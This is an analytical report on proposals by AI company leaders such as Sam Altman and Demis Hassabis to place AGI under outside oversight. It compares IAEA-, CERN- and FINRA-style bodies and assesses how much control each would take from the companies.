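# AI Executives' Proposals to Put AGI Under International or Public Oversight

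## What would it mean to hand oversight of AGI to a public body?

Since 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies have argued that outside bodies should oversee the most powerful AI, while their companies have continued competing to build it. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He founded the company with several others, including Greg Brockman, now its president, and Ilya Sutskever, who has since left to start a laboratory called Safe Superintelligence. Demis Hassabis co-founded and runs DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.

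Three terms recur in their proposals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models the term covers change as the technology advances. The choice of term matters to a regulator because frontier models already exist and an expert could draw up a rough list of them, whereas a rule about AGI or superintelligence takes effect only once somebody decides that a system qualifies.

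The executives' statements became more specific in 2026. In July, Hassabis called for a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary, as Constantin reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). In August, Altman was worried that a few powerful companies were dominating AI development, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*, although OpenAI is one of those companies. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a standards body for themselves, modeled on the regulator that oversees US brokers, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence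 becomes relative to people.

One reason for an AI company to ask for outside oversight is that it would lose ground to competitors if it slowed down alone. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that laboratories keep to the limits, or what would happen to one that did not.

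Those gaps matter because "oversight" can mean anything from advice to public ownership. The executives have mostly explained what they want by pointing to existing institutions, which do very different jobs. OpenAI's leaders asked in 2023 for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Hassabis has spoken of a CERN for AGI, and the 2026 plans borrow from FINRA, which regulates brokers.

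### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA, founded in 1957, both promotes and polices civil nuclear power. Its statute requires it to seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, so far as it is able, that its help does not further any military purpose.

The agency has no general right to walk into a country's nuclear plants. A state first has to consent, by signing a safeguards agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits states without nuclear weapons to sign one, and the IAEA's board approved the standard text in 1972, according to a US Department of Energy timeline. The checking then goes roughly like this:

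1. The state keeps accounts of the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and declares to the agency what it has and where.
2. Inspectors visit, take their own measurements and compare what they find with the declaration.
3. They leave seals and cameras behind and come back to check them. Some of the equipment sends its data off site.
4. For each part of a plant, the agency works out how much material nobody can account for, and how accurate that figure is.

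The arrangement also protects the state, because it can object to a particular inspector, the agency may ask only for the information it needs, and the agency's staff must not disclose industrial secrets.

If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The ten members most advanced in nuclear technology always have seats on the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment that the agency or its members supplied. The agency can also suspend the state's membership rights, but it cannot close an enrichment plant. Stronger measures, such as sanctions, have to come from the Security Council, where five states hold vetoes.

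A tutorial from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks, lists Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria among the countries that the IAEA's Board has reported to the UN Security Council. North Korea still tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. After decades of dealing with Iran, the Board was still asking for information. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) is the Director General's response to the Board's request for a full account of Iran's cooperation and of whether it might hold undeclared nuclear material.

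For AI, the most important feature of the IAEA's safeguards agreements is probably that they bind governments. A company that runs a reactor admits inspectors because its government has signed. An IAEA-style agency could therefore oversee OpenAI or Google only through the states where they operate, and the United States above all would have to join and make its companies comply. IAEA inspections also depend on counting nuclear material, and people disagree about whether AI has anything as easy to count.

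### CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory at Geneva, is funded and governed jointly by its member states, and it does research itself rather than inspecting others. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which came into force in September 1954, gives each member state one vote on a Council, to which it can send up to two delegates. The Council sets scientific policy, approves programmes and budgets, and appoints the Director-General who heads the laboratory. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two thirds of the states voting, and admitting a new member needs the agreement of every existing one.

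Member states' contributions to CERN are based on national income. For 2026, Germany pays about 20.4% of the total, France about 13% and Estonia less than 0.2%, but the three have equal votes. CERN's Convention rules out work for military requirements and requires that results be "published or otherwise made generally available". Staff may not take instructions from any government.

The member states, acting through CERN's Council, decide everything inside the laboratory but have no authority outside it, so CERN cannot stop a university or a company from building its own accelerator. Chatham House, a London think tank, saw a similar limit for AI. A CERN-like body that concentrated on safety research would be unlikely to control the most capable systems and would depend on commercial laboratories for information about them. A CERN-style project therefore takes control away from companies only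 if it replaces their work, or if a separate law stops them from doing the same work in parallel.

### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates US brokerage firms. It is the usual example of a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for that industry under a government agency's supervision. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

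The industry funds FINRA, and taxpayers contribute nothing. Regulatory fees on member firms made up 60% of its $1.66 billion in operating revenue in 2025. Most of the rest came from charges for services, such as registrations and qualification exams, and from contract work for stock exchanges and other regulators. FINRA's board also approved $150 million in rebates to member firms that year, which regulators can't usually do.

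FINRA's rules are binding on its members, however. In 2025, it carried out 970 risk-based examinations of firms and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by specific concerns. It suspended 235 people and four firms, barred 187 people, and expelled one firm. Expulsion generally ends a brokerage's business, because US law requires nearly all firms that deal in securities with the public to be members.

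The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, supervises FINRA. FINRA is not part of the government, according to its *2025 industry snapshot*, but the SEC examines its budget, governance, pay and regulatory programme. FINRA must also file any new fee with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.

Representatives of FINRA's member firms sit on its board and committees, and can serve as adjudicators in some disciplinary cases. As a safeguard, public governors must outnumber industry ones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy doubted that this is enough, since the public members may also acquire conflicts of interest. They compared AI companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that paid the agencies rating their bonds, an arrangement that damaged public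 trust in the agencies in the 2008 crisis. FINRA is also funded by thousands of firms, while an AI equivalent would depend on a handful of companies and might struggle without the money from any one of them.

### What a company could lose

Control of a frontier model consists of five decisions, which its developer now makes more or less alone: whether to train the model, whether to release it, how it behaves, who may inspect it and who gets the profits. An outside body can have one of five levels of power over these decisions. From weakest to strongest, it may advise, require disclosure, inspect, veto or own. The table shows who makes the final decision in each case.

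| Level of outside power | Training | Release | Behaviour | Inspection | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Require disclosure | Company | Company | Company | Company, but it must hand over listed information | Company |
| Inspect | Company | Company | Company | Outside body | Company |
| Veto | Company, unless the veto covers training | Outside body | Shared | Outside body | Company |
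| Own | Outside body | Outside body | Outside body | Outside body | Outside body |

Suppose a company has trained a model and plans to release it in a month. The company's own tests suggest that the model is very good at finding flaws in other people's software, which would help both defenders and thieves.

If a public body can only advise, a company can ignore its recommendation to delay a model's release. The company may not even have to show the body the model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy described the situation similarly in July 2026, saying that companies grant outsiders access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time.

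A public body with the power to require disclosure can make a company hand over its test results before going ahead. If the results become public, customers and legislators may object and the company may reconsider, but nobody can compel it to. The company also chooses which tests to run and writes up the results itself, with no inspectors to check its account as they would a country's nuclear declaration.

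Inspectors would run their own tests, read the company's records and question its staff, and the company could no longer choose who examined its models. If the inspectors found a model more dangerous than the company had admitted, they could report it to a government, but the company could still release the model unless the government acted first. The IAEA has roughly this power over states, with one exception. For projects it assists, its Statute provides for it to approve the design of reactors and other equipment on safety and non-military grounds.

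At the veto level, the company needs the body's permission. The body can refuse, or it can agree on condition that the model refuses certain requests, which gives the body some control over how the model behaves. If the veto covers only release, the company can still train the model and use it internally to write software or help build the next model. To prevent the model from being created, the body would need a veto before training. FINRA's power to expel a firm is a blunter veto, since it determines who may do business but leaves most decisions about particular products to the firms.

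If a public body owned the model, the company would no longer make any decisions about it. The same engineers might work on it, but they would work for something like CERN's Council, which would also decide what to publish and how to use any income. The company would keep its control over models it built outside the project. Ownership is the strongest level of oversight, but it covers only the model owned, so a government that also wanted to control rival models would need a veto over them.

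This leaves open who controls the outside body. If the companies choose most of its board, a veto moves the decision from each company to the industry as a group. That falls short of public control, though it may still be useful because it stops the least careful company from acting alone.

A company that submits its models for approval voluntarily, and can stop whenever it likes, has not really given up control over their release. Existing institutions differ a good deal in how easily members can leave. A state can withdraw from the IAEA by giving written notice, although under the Statute it remains bound by the contracts it made for agency projects. A brokerage can also resign from FINRA, but it would generally have to stop dealing with the public.

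## What did OpenAI's leaders propose in 2023?

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's leaders twice called for outside control of the most powerful AI. On 16 May, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license such systems. On 22 May, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority for superintelligence in a short OpenAI blog post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023).

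The three men presented the post as initial thinking. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. To prepare, they wanted the leading developers to coordinate, an international authority to supervise them, and researchers to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. Only coordination and supervision would take decisions away from a company.

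### Two ways to coordinate

One option was for major governments to set up a project that many existing efforts would join. "Governance of Superintelligence" did not say who would own the resulting models or what would happen to the companies' products. If the project worked like CERN, a council of governments would take over most of the decisions that OpenAI makes about its frontier models. It could also be a much looser consortium, in which each company kept its models and shared some research.

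Alternatively, the developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, backed by a new organisation. This would restrict training itself, and it would probably disadvantage the leader most. If company A were a year ahead of company B, A would have to wait once it reached its annual limit, while B could keep improving until it caught up. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier and was one of the leaders, so the idea was not obviously in its commercial interest.

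Enforcing a limit on capability would require measuring it, and OpenAI's leaders did not say how to do that. Compute is easier to measure, but Altman had told the Senate that a compute threshold might have to come down as developers discovered more efficient algorithms. A yearly cap on compute would have the same problem, because a laboratory could use better algorithms to build a much more capable model without exceeding the cap.

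### An IAEA for superintelligence

OpenAI's leaders also thought the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any effort above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment and set levels of security. They suggested that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable.

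Such a body would be stronger than the IAEA, because a power to restrict deployment is at least a partial veto over release. However, OpenAI's leaders did not list a power to forbid training, so a company might be able to build a superintelligence first and argue about its use afterwards. They also left it unclear whether "deployment" includes a company's own use of its model. Internal use may matter more than public release for a system that can do the work of a large corporation.

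OpenAI proposed introducing international oversight in stages. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the practices that an agency might one day require, and individual countries could then impose them. The plan included no way to force anyone to move from one stage to the next.

OpenAI's leaders gave no number for the threshold and no date for the authority beyond the word "eventually". They did not say who would sit on it, or whether governments, companies or scientists would vote. They also specified no penalties and no next step if a company above the threshold refused inspectors, whereas the IAEA can refer such a refusal to the UN Security Council.

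### The exemption, and the case against stopping

OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. This exemption would have covered everything OpenAI was selling at the time. The company argued that existing systems were very useful, that their risks were similar to those of other internet technologies, and that society would probably handle those risks appropriately. It also worried that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would take attention away from the dangerous systems.

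OpenAI's leaders gave two reasons not to stop building superintelligence. They expected it to make the world much better, through economic growth and progress in areas such as education. They also thought that stopping it would be risky and difficult. The cost of building it was falling every year and more groups were trying, so a ban would need something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

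This argument also counts, at least partly, against their own proposal. If superintelligence becomes cheap enough for many groups to build, an authority will struggle to find everyone above the threshold, just as it would to enforce a ban. OpenAI's leaders could reply that a regulator needs less surveillance than a ban does, because large companies have a reason to cooperate if they can still build and sell. That seems right for a handful of companies with enormous data centres, but much less convincing for a small group that wants to stay hidden.

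### The licensing agency

Altman's Senate testimony filled some of the gaps, though for a national agency. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific reforms, Altman gave three, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024):

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
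2. The government would set safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release. One test might look at whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
3. Independent experts would audit models against those standards, so that the public did not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

Unlike the blog post, this plan includes a penalty. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the agency should be able to put a developer out of business by withdrawing its licence, and Altman agreed that it clearly should. Altman also spoke of licensing both development and release, and of standards that a model would have to meet before training.

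He was less clear about which models would need a licence. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be easiest, but that he preferred to define the line by what a model can do. Pressed for examples, he suggested models that could help create novel biological agents and models that could persuade people or influence their beliefs.

The persuasion test could have applied to products that already existed. Altman told the senators that models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, cited an unpublished study in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. Yet when Senator Mazie Hirono asked how licensing would work, Altman replied that it was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI. He may have meant a much stronger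 form of persuasion, but he did not say how much stronger.

Altman asked for less in his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, which called for "licensing or registration requirements" above a crucial threshold, along with incentives to comply. Registration is much weaker than licensing, because a company that only has to register can tell the government what it is doing and carry on.

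Altman answered senators' follow-up questions in *Questions for the Record* (2023) on 22 June. He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models, but left open how to define them. He wrote that licence holders could have to assess a model's risks before deploying it, which would leave the first assessment with the company. Kennedy asked for a specific list of tests that a model has to pass before release. Altman enclosed OpenAI's published account of how it had evaluated GPT-4 but no such list, so a licensing agency would have had to develop most of its tests itself. He explained that OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets and at other times relied on broader judgements about whether it understood the risks well enough.

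Altman did not support a pause. Senator Josh Hawley asked him about an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman answered that OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it and was not yet training GPT-5. He preferred safety standards to a fixed pause, since nobody had said what would happen after the six months. He expected developers would one day need to pause because of something they did not understand, but saw no reason to do so yet.

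### How Altman repeated the IAEA idea

Altman had already cited the IAEA as a precedent at the Senate hearing, before the blog post, though he admitted that a call for global regulation sounded naive. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because advanced chips were in limited supply and the United States had power over the companies involved. Later in the hearing, he told Graham that the controls did not have to come from a world organisation, as long as they had global effect.

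In Abu Dhabi on 6 June 2023, Sam Altman again suggested an agency like the IAEA and described AI as an "existential risk", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (Euronews, 2023).

By January 2024, Altman had told Bill Gates that inspections of AI models might resemble the IAEA's and that this now felt possible to him, according to Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024). He had been less sure before travelling around the world in 2023. The inspecting agency would deal with only a handful of the most powerful systems, which he called "still hypothetical", as quoted in Fox Business' *Bill Gates floats 'global government' during discussion of AI regulation*.

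Altman also told Gates that he expected systems with 100,000 or even a million times the compute of GPT-4. He did not propose either figure as a threshold, but the threshold chosen would determine when an agency began inspections. If the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every six months, an agency with a threshold of ten times GPT-4 would begin less than two years after GPT-4. With a threshold of 100,000 times, which takes about 17 doublings, it would begin after more than eight years.

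When Altman testified before the Senate again in May 2025, he asked for sensible regulation that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described this testimony as very different from what he had said there two years earlier.

### Letting the public decide

OpenAI's leaders also wrote in the blog post that decisions about the most powerful systems, including decisions to deploy them, "must have strong public oversight", and that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI. Within those limits, individual users would have a lot of control. The leaders admitted that they did not know how to design a process for this. Around the same time, Brockman mentioned Wikipedia as an inspiration, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power*.

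Three days after the post, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 each from the company's non-profit arm for experiments in making decisions about AI democratically. Each team had to involve at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October and release its code. The suggested questions concerned how a chatbot should behave, such as whether it should give medical or legal advice, how it should describe the views of public figures, and who should appear in a picture when the user asks only for "a CEO".

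These are real questions, but much smaller than whether to build or release a superintelligence. OpenAI said it chose model behaviour because it could change a model to follow a recommendation and compare the two versions. It also said that the results would not bind it, at least for now, and that the programme could not replace government regulation.

OpenAI's grant program received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked the ten winners, and the company described their results in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One team held workshops in which experts worked through specific cases, another built a chatbot that helped people set out their values, and a third gave participants voting tokens to show how strongly they felt.

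The most encouraging result came from a team called Collective Dialogues, which looked for policies that opposing groups could all accept. Every guideline that its US participants produced, even on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. A clause calling for regular updates to the policy averaged 85% support. But in every session, a small group felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and was outvoted.

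Other findings make it harder to treat the results as a public mandate. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Most struggled to recruit people with poor access to technology. A team in the Philippines found that speech recognition tools worked poorly in the languages its participants spoke. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be happier with how the models behaved. A company that consults the public mainly over the internet may therefore overestimate how satisfied people are with its models.

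In January 2024, OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to continue the work. The team would build a system to collect public views on model behaviour and encode them in OpenAI's models, and would run pilots with the grant winners' prototypes. A VentureBeat column asked whether the effort was more than PR. The experiments did have real participants and published code, but OpenAI did not commit to following the public's preferences, and it would still train the models itself.

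### How much control would OpenAI have lost?

The table applies the five decisions to each proposal, for a model above the threshold.

| Proposal | Training | Release | Behaviour | Inspection | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-run project | Project, if it owns the model | Project, if it owns the model | Project, if it owns the model | Project, if it owns the model | Not stated |
| Yearly cap on capability | Company, within the cap | Company | Company | Not stated | Company |
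| International authority | Company | Authority can restrict it | Company, within national rules | Authority | Company |
| US licensing agency | Agency | Agency | Shared, through safety standards | Agency and independent auditors | Company |
| Democratic Inputs grants | Company | Company | Company, after hearing advice | Company | Company |

Of the proposals with any detail, the licensing agency would have taken the most control from OpenAI, because it could have vetoed both the training and the release of models. The government-run project could have taken more, but only if it owned the models. The international authority would have taken the next most, with the power to inspect and a partial veto. OpenAI wanted it to let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. No proposal would clearly have taken away OpenAI's profits.

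Under the international plan, OpenAI would have kept all five decisions for any model below the threshold. Every OpenAI product was below it in May 2023. The company was offering to give up control at a future point it had not defined, and the only part of the plan that could start at once was voluntary.

### The first criticisms

Some senators doubted that an agency would work. Hawley said that US agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles" around an agency that lacked money and expertise. He listed the IAEA among regulators with more failures than successes. A few days later, Quartz made a similar point about the blog post: North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors and left the agency, and budget cuts had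 made inspections harder.

Marcus supported an agency but warned that rules could become so burdensome that only large companies could comply. Altman shared the concern and said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. The exemption serves that purpose by sparing small companies and open-source developers, but it also spares the large companies' current products.

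The main objection is that rules for a future technology draw attention away from the products people already use. Christina Montgomery of IBM made a similar point at the hearing, before the blog post appeared. She opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest. Asked about the dangers of creating an agency, she named the risk of "not holding companies accountable for the harms that they're causing today", such as election misinformation. Hirono was not convinced by regulating AI by use, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

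OpenAI justified the exemption by arguing that a regulator that spreads its effort over ordinary chatbots may miss the system that could cause a catastrophe. This is a good argument for giving the new authority a narrow job, but it doesn't show that existing law was enough for the chatbots. The comparison with other internet technologies was an odd choice here, because Senator Dick Durbin had told Altman at the hearing that he was unhappy with the results of leaving online platforms alone, and Altman had replied, "Me, either."

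At the hearing, Altman did back some rules for existing products, including independent audits, clear labels on AI-generated images and a right for users to keep their data out of training. In the same months, OpenAI was lobbying over the EU's AI Act, which would cover products already on sale.

Regulation can cover both present and future systems, so the objection is strongest if the threshold never takes effect. Quartz noted that it was unclear which models OpenAI wanted to exempt. Unless someone outside the companies decides when a model has crossed the threshold, a developer can stay exempt by judging its own model to be below it.

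## What does Demis Hassabis mean by a CERN for AGI?

OpenAI's leaders mentioned a joint project run by governments once, in 2023, as one of several options, while Hassabis has raised the idea repeatedly for years. He would like the world's best scientists to do the final research before AGI together, slowly, in an international institution like CERN. He has described this in interviews and at conferences but appears never to have published a design. His statements therefore leave open whether Google DeepMind would keep building its own models alongside the project or hand that work over to it. How much control Google would lose depends almost entirely on which of these happened.

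### How the idea changed

In October 2023, as the UK prepared to host an AI safety summit, Hassabis described three institutions in an interview for Dan Milmo's Guardian article *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (2023). He wanted to start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess research and report to governments. Next he hoped for "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety", and then, "maybe" and "one day", a version of the IAEA that "actually audits these things". He warned that none of these comparisons was directly applicable to AI, in remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*.

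Only the auditor, which Hassabis put last of the three, would have taken a decision away from Google. A panel like the IPCC can only advise, and a safety laboratory can only study what companies give it access to.

Hassabis later proposed a much larger role for the project. On Google DeepMind's podcast in 2024, he said he still thought a CERN for AI was the best path for the final few years of work on AGI. In February 2025, on stage in Paris with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, he said he hoped for a "CERN for AGI" in which countries would collaborate on the last few steps towards the first AGIs, according to the transcript in Gee (2026), in *Letters #314/315*. He also wanted a counterpart to the IAEA to distinguish sensible projects from reckless ones, and ideally a governing body like the UN, though he thought geopolitics made that unlikely.

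A CERN for AI safety would study models that others build, while a CERN for AGI would build its own. Hassabis hasn't explained why he shifted from the first idea to the second, and he may not see it as a shift, since he has also called a CERN for AGI an old dream of his.

For much of 2025 he talked about cooperation more generally. In April, he told TIME that what kept him up at night was cooperation between countries, companies and researchers "as we get towards the final steps of AGI". In the same interview, published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he asked for international standards on how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how people use them. At the SXSW festival in London on 2 June, he said meaningful cooperation was "looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to an AFP report in The Star,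 *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'*. That February, the United States and the UK had refused to sign a statement on AI that 58 countries backed at a summit in Paris. Neither the TIME interview nor AFP's report mentions a CERN.

The idea came up again at Davos in January 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. He answered "I think so" and described "an international CERN equivalent for AI" in which the best minds would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way". The exchange appears in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which quotes a newsletter by the writer Robert Wright.

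By spring 2026, Hassabis was describing a CERN for AGI as something that should have happened. He told the video journalist Cleo Abram that in his "ideal world" scientists would be working in a "CERN-like effort", according to a transcript from Versolexis. In May, he told Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford, that with a magic wand he would have built AGI in "a research facility, perhaps like a CERN". Stanford's business school published that conversation in June as a podcast transcript (McDowell, 2026). The plan he published in July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, instead proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA.

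### What he wants to pool

Hassabis wants the final steps to AGI to be a joint effort, so somebody would have to decide when they begin. In Paris, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within about five years, and he kept to that estimate at Davos. By the time he spoke to Abram, he thought the world was already in "the latter stages of building it", so by his own account it was time for a joint project.

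He also has a rough idea of what current models lack. They do not keep learning after training, they plan poorly over long periods, and they are better at answering scientific questions than at finding good ones. At Davos, he said he expected AGI to need fewer than five further breakthroughs, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). He gave about even odds that transformers, the design behind today's language models, would reach AGI without any further breakthroughs.

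If AGI mainly needs new ideas, a CERN for AGI with a few hundred good researchers might find them, and the companies could keep their data centres and products. If it mainly needs larger versions of existing models, the project couldn't begin without the chips, data and models that Google and a few rivals own, so it would have to take over a large part of those companies or persuade them to contribute it.

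Secrecy would be another difficulty. CERN publishes its results, but Hassabis has said that AGI is an exception to the general rule that openness is good, because nobody can recall a published model. He wants to give good scientists access while keeping it from criminals and hostile states. A joint AGI project would probably have to hire guards, vet its staff and keep its results secret, which would make it less like CERN and more like a weapons laboratory.

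### How slow it would be

The project is meant to go slowly. Scientists would criticise each other's ideas, test each step and understand it before taking the next one. Hassabis told Levin that AGI might arrive ten years later as a result, and told Abram it might take "even two decades longer".

He does not think people would have to wait that long for the benefits. Developers could use parts of the general research to build narrow systems, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. DeepMind has used it on about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, and put the predictions online for free. More than three million researchers have used AlphaFold. He would have preferred to see many more systems like it, and perhaps cures for some cancers, while the work on AGI continued at its own pace.

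Hassabis gave Abram good reasons to doubt this picture. Competition has made progress faster and has let the public use technology that is only three to six months behind what the laboratories have, so people can get used to AI gradually instead of meeting AGI all at once. He also thinks a developer cannot fully understand a system until millions of people have tried to break it, however good its own testers are. This last reason is a safety argument against a closed facility. A joint project could bring in outside testers, but it would lose the free, large-scale testing that a commercial release provides.

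### Who would take part

At Davos, Hassabis said he wanted "all the best minds in the world", with philosophers, social scientists and economists working alongside the engineers to decide what people want from AGI. A year earlier, he had wanted to involve governments, companies, academics and civil society but had no specific plan for cooperation, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025).

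These lists include who would take part but not who would vote. At CERN, only member states vote. A philosopher employed by an AGI project might have a lot of influence or none, depending on whether the people who control the budget have to listen.

The hardest question is whether to include China. Hassabis estimated at Davos that the best Chinese companies were perhaps six months behind the frontier. Excluding China would leave out the West's most important competitor, but including it would require the US government to share its most valuable technology with its main rival. On another Davos panel with Hassabis, Amodei doubted that the two countries could make an enforceable agreement to slow down. He would rather stop selling advanced chips to China, which would leave only the competition between Western companies. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work that out between themselves.

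That panel's moderator was less hopeful and told Amodei that a CERN-like organisation was a million years away from the real world.

### Why nobody starts alone

Hassabis argued at Davos that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. At Stanford he called the situation a prisoners' dilemma, in which a laboratory that takes longer to make its model safe falls behind one that doesn't.

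To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two laboratories can each be careful or fast. If both are careful, each gets 3 points, and if both are fast, each gets 1. If only one is fast, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Whatever laboratory B does, laboratory A gets one point more by being fast. The same is true for B, so both choose to be fast and get 1, although both would prefer 3. A joint project that replaced both laboratories would solve the problem because it would have no rival to race.

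But the numbers may be wrong. Hassabis also told Levin that nobody in the industry wants a catastrophe. Suppose racing is so dangerous that a laboratory that races alone gets 2 points instead of 4. Each laboratory then does best by being careful, as long as it trusts the other to be careful too. Reliable inspections could give them enough trust without a merger. So the case for a CERN over an IAEA depends partly on whether the companies' leaders would still race if they could see that their rivals had slowed down.

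The argument also applies better to a pause than to a research project. CERN began with twelve European states and without the United States. Google could give a joint safety laboratory some computing time and access to its models now without slowing its own work, and the laboratory would be useful if two or three other companies did the same. Only a project that replaced the companies' own work would need nearly everyone to join at the start.

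Wright thought Hassabis's answer to Chang was easy to give, because nobody expects all the other companies to agree to a pause. Hassabis drew a similar response on the panel with Amodei when he said it would be better for the world if AGI took longer. The moderator pointed out that he and Amodei could do something about that.

Google DeepMind probably could not slow the whole field by stopping. In April 2026, Hassabis described his company as only one actor among five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories (quoted in Fortune, 2026). His fallback is cooperation between the people who run the laboratories. He considers himself on good terms with nearly all of them, and he mentioned working closely with Anthropic on safety and security. Cooperation may well reduce some risks, but each company can withdraw at any time.

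### The powers he has not assigned

Applying the five decisions to what Hassabis has said leaves most of them open.

- **Training:** The project would do the final steps, but he has not said whether companies would have to stop doing them too.
- **Release:** He has not said who would decide that an AGI was ready to use, or who could overrule that decision.
- **Behaviour:** He wants all of society involved in working out what the technology is for. He has proposed no vote, assembly or other procedure for this.
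- **Inspection:** A separate body like the IAEA would watch the various projects. It is unclear whether it could also inspect the joint one.
- **Profits:** He told Levin that it would be wrong for only a few companies or nations to benefit. He thinks economists urgently need to work out how to share the gains.

Military use is also unsettled. CERN's Convention rules out military work. According to Perrigo, Google promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014 not to let DeepMind's AI be used for military purposes, but it has since dropped the pledge and sells its services to armed forces. Hassabis defended the change by saying the world had become more dangerous. A government that shared his view might not join a project that banned military work as CERN does.

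### What others have designed

Others have worked out plans for a joint project in more detail, and the plans differ mainly in what would happen to AI companies.

The mildest proposal comes from Lewis Ho and colleagues in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the paper is the closest thing to a design from Hassabis's own company. Their "AI Safety Project" would bring leading researchers together and give them a lot of computing power and access to advanced models to study how to make AI safe. CERN was one of their examples, and the project closely resembles the "Cern for AI safety" that Hassabis described a few months later. Its weakness is that it would depend on AI companies for both models and safety researchers, and the researchers might be more useful if they stayed at the companies.

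The same paper describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership between governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced AI, mainly to spread access to it, especially in countries that might otherwise go without. It would have to avoid spreading dangerous capabilities along with useful ones. The model would not require Google to stop competing with the partnership.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has studied how such an institution could work in practice, mostly for Europe. CFG's *CERN for AI* recommends entrepreneurial leadership, dedicated centres for staff and computing, several levels of security and a system for sharing the benefits. The institution would partner with private companies and decide how open to be as circumstances changed. The follow-up, *Building CERN for AI*, lists among its contributors a policy researcher from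 Google DeepMind and Miles Brundage, formerly a senior policy adviser at OpenAI. Their contributions don't commit either company to supporting a public institution.

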